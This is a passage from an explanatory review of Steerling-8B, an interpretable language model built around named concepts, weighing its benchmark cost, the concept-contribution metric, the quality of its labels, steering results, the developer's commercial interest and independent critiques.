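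Other training choices may have lowered Steerling-8B's scores. In the first stage, the proportion of masked tokens rose steadily until the model had little context left, and its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Madsen and colleagues traced the drop to the masking schedule. The second stage used a gentler schedule and better data, and raised MMLU by 17 points. Differences of this size between training recipes would hide a tax of a few percent, or create the appearance of one.

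Steerling-8B compares less favourably after instruction tuning. It averages 33.6 on six tests, about a quarter below the 45.4 average of the five other models compared. The gap could come from differences in fine-tuning as easily as from the concept module.

Even so, the benchmarks make a very large tax unlikely. Steerling-8B does about as well as some ordinary models trained with twice as much compute, whereas weight-sparse transformers needed at least 100 times as much compute as dense ones.

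### How much goes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure *concept contribution*, the share of each token's score that comes from concepts instead of the remainder. They add up the absolute sizes of the contributions:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

This share grows with scale. The curve fitted to the diffusion models rises from about 72% at the smallest budget in the sweep to 82% at the largest. For Steerling-8B, the curve predicted 91.5%, but the actual share was 87.6%, rising to 89.3% after instruction tuning. During the model's first stage of training, the share rose from 62% to 85%.

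These figures overstate how much of a prediction a person can read, because the measure also counts the unnamed concepts. Those outnumber the named ones three to one, and the paper gives no separate figure for the named ones. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, giving the unnamed concepts unrestricted directions, instead of combinations of 256, raised concept contribution from about 80% to 90% with no change to the named concepts.

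The absolute values cause another problem when contributions cancel. Suppose the named concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1. The total is 2, and half of it comes from the remainder, yet concept contribution is 95%. The measure also counts any part of a contribution that raises every token's score equally, even though that part doesn't affect the model's prediction.

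A named concept may also encode information that its name doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Removing it would change the token scores exactly as the arithmetic predicts, but the label would mislead whoever removed it. Their evidence that the labels fit is encouraging but limited. A language model rated how well each concept's most strongly promoted words matched its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning. Human annotators saw only lists of characteristic words for 100 concepts, and judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses.

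Instruction tuning made the named and unnamed concepts overlap more, raising a measure of their dependence from 1.55 to 2.86 (lower is better). If the two share information, a developer who switches off a named concept may leave much of that concept's information in the unnamed ones.

### Whether the concepts give control

The main practical use of the layer is *steering*, which means making a concept stronger or weaker while the model writes. Steering worked poorly after the first stage of training. Madsen and colleagues tried it on 72 randomly chosen concepts, and about a third never became active at any strength they tried. Steering brought out the target concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt, but it produced worse text. On a combined score for concept and quality, with a maximum of 2, steering got 1.02 and prompting got 1.16.

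The second stage included four short phases in which the model practised responding to steering, and the score rose to 1.15. In a separate test of these phases, five benchmark scores hardly changed, so the phases seem to do little harm. However, steering only matched what a prompt had achieved before the extra training.

Weakening a concept is closer than strengthening one to what a developer needs for dangerous knowledge, but the published scores cover only strengthening. Weakening a concept also doesn't delete anything from the transformer, where the model does most of its computation. The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers and localises how knowledge affects the output, but the knowledge itself can remain spread over the network. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable. As with NULLs, weakening a concept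 gives no protection once the weights are public.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, is the last author of the technical paper, and the company offers Steerling-8B to users through its product Clarity. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) presents the approach as a new paradigm for AI. Independent tests are therefore important, and so far there are few.

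In the forum post *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this objection, because each named concept's contribution is added to the scores, so changing the contribution changes the scores. There is still a concern that the unnamed concepts and the remainder account for the important parts of the model's decisions.

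The most direct outside test is *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct a language model's errors, even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. The researchers replaced Steerling-8B's predicted concept activations with their own values, and tested other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model. The result suggests that readable concepts don't guarantee useful control, but the test may have put Steerling-8B at a disadvantage. The paper describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but they range over subjects such as law, philosophy and technology. The version of Steerling-8B that Guide Labs had released a month earlier was also a base model, without the instruction tuning that Qwen had received.
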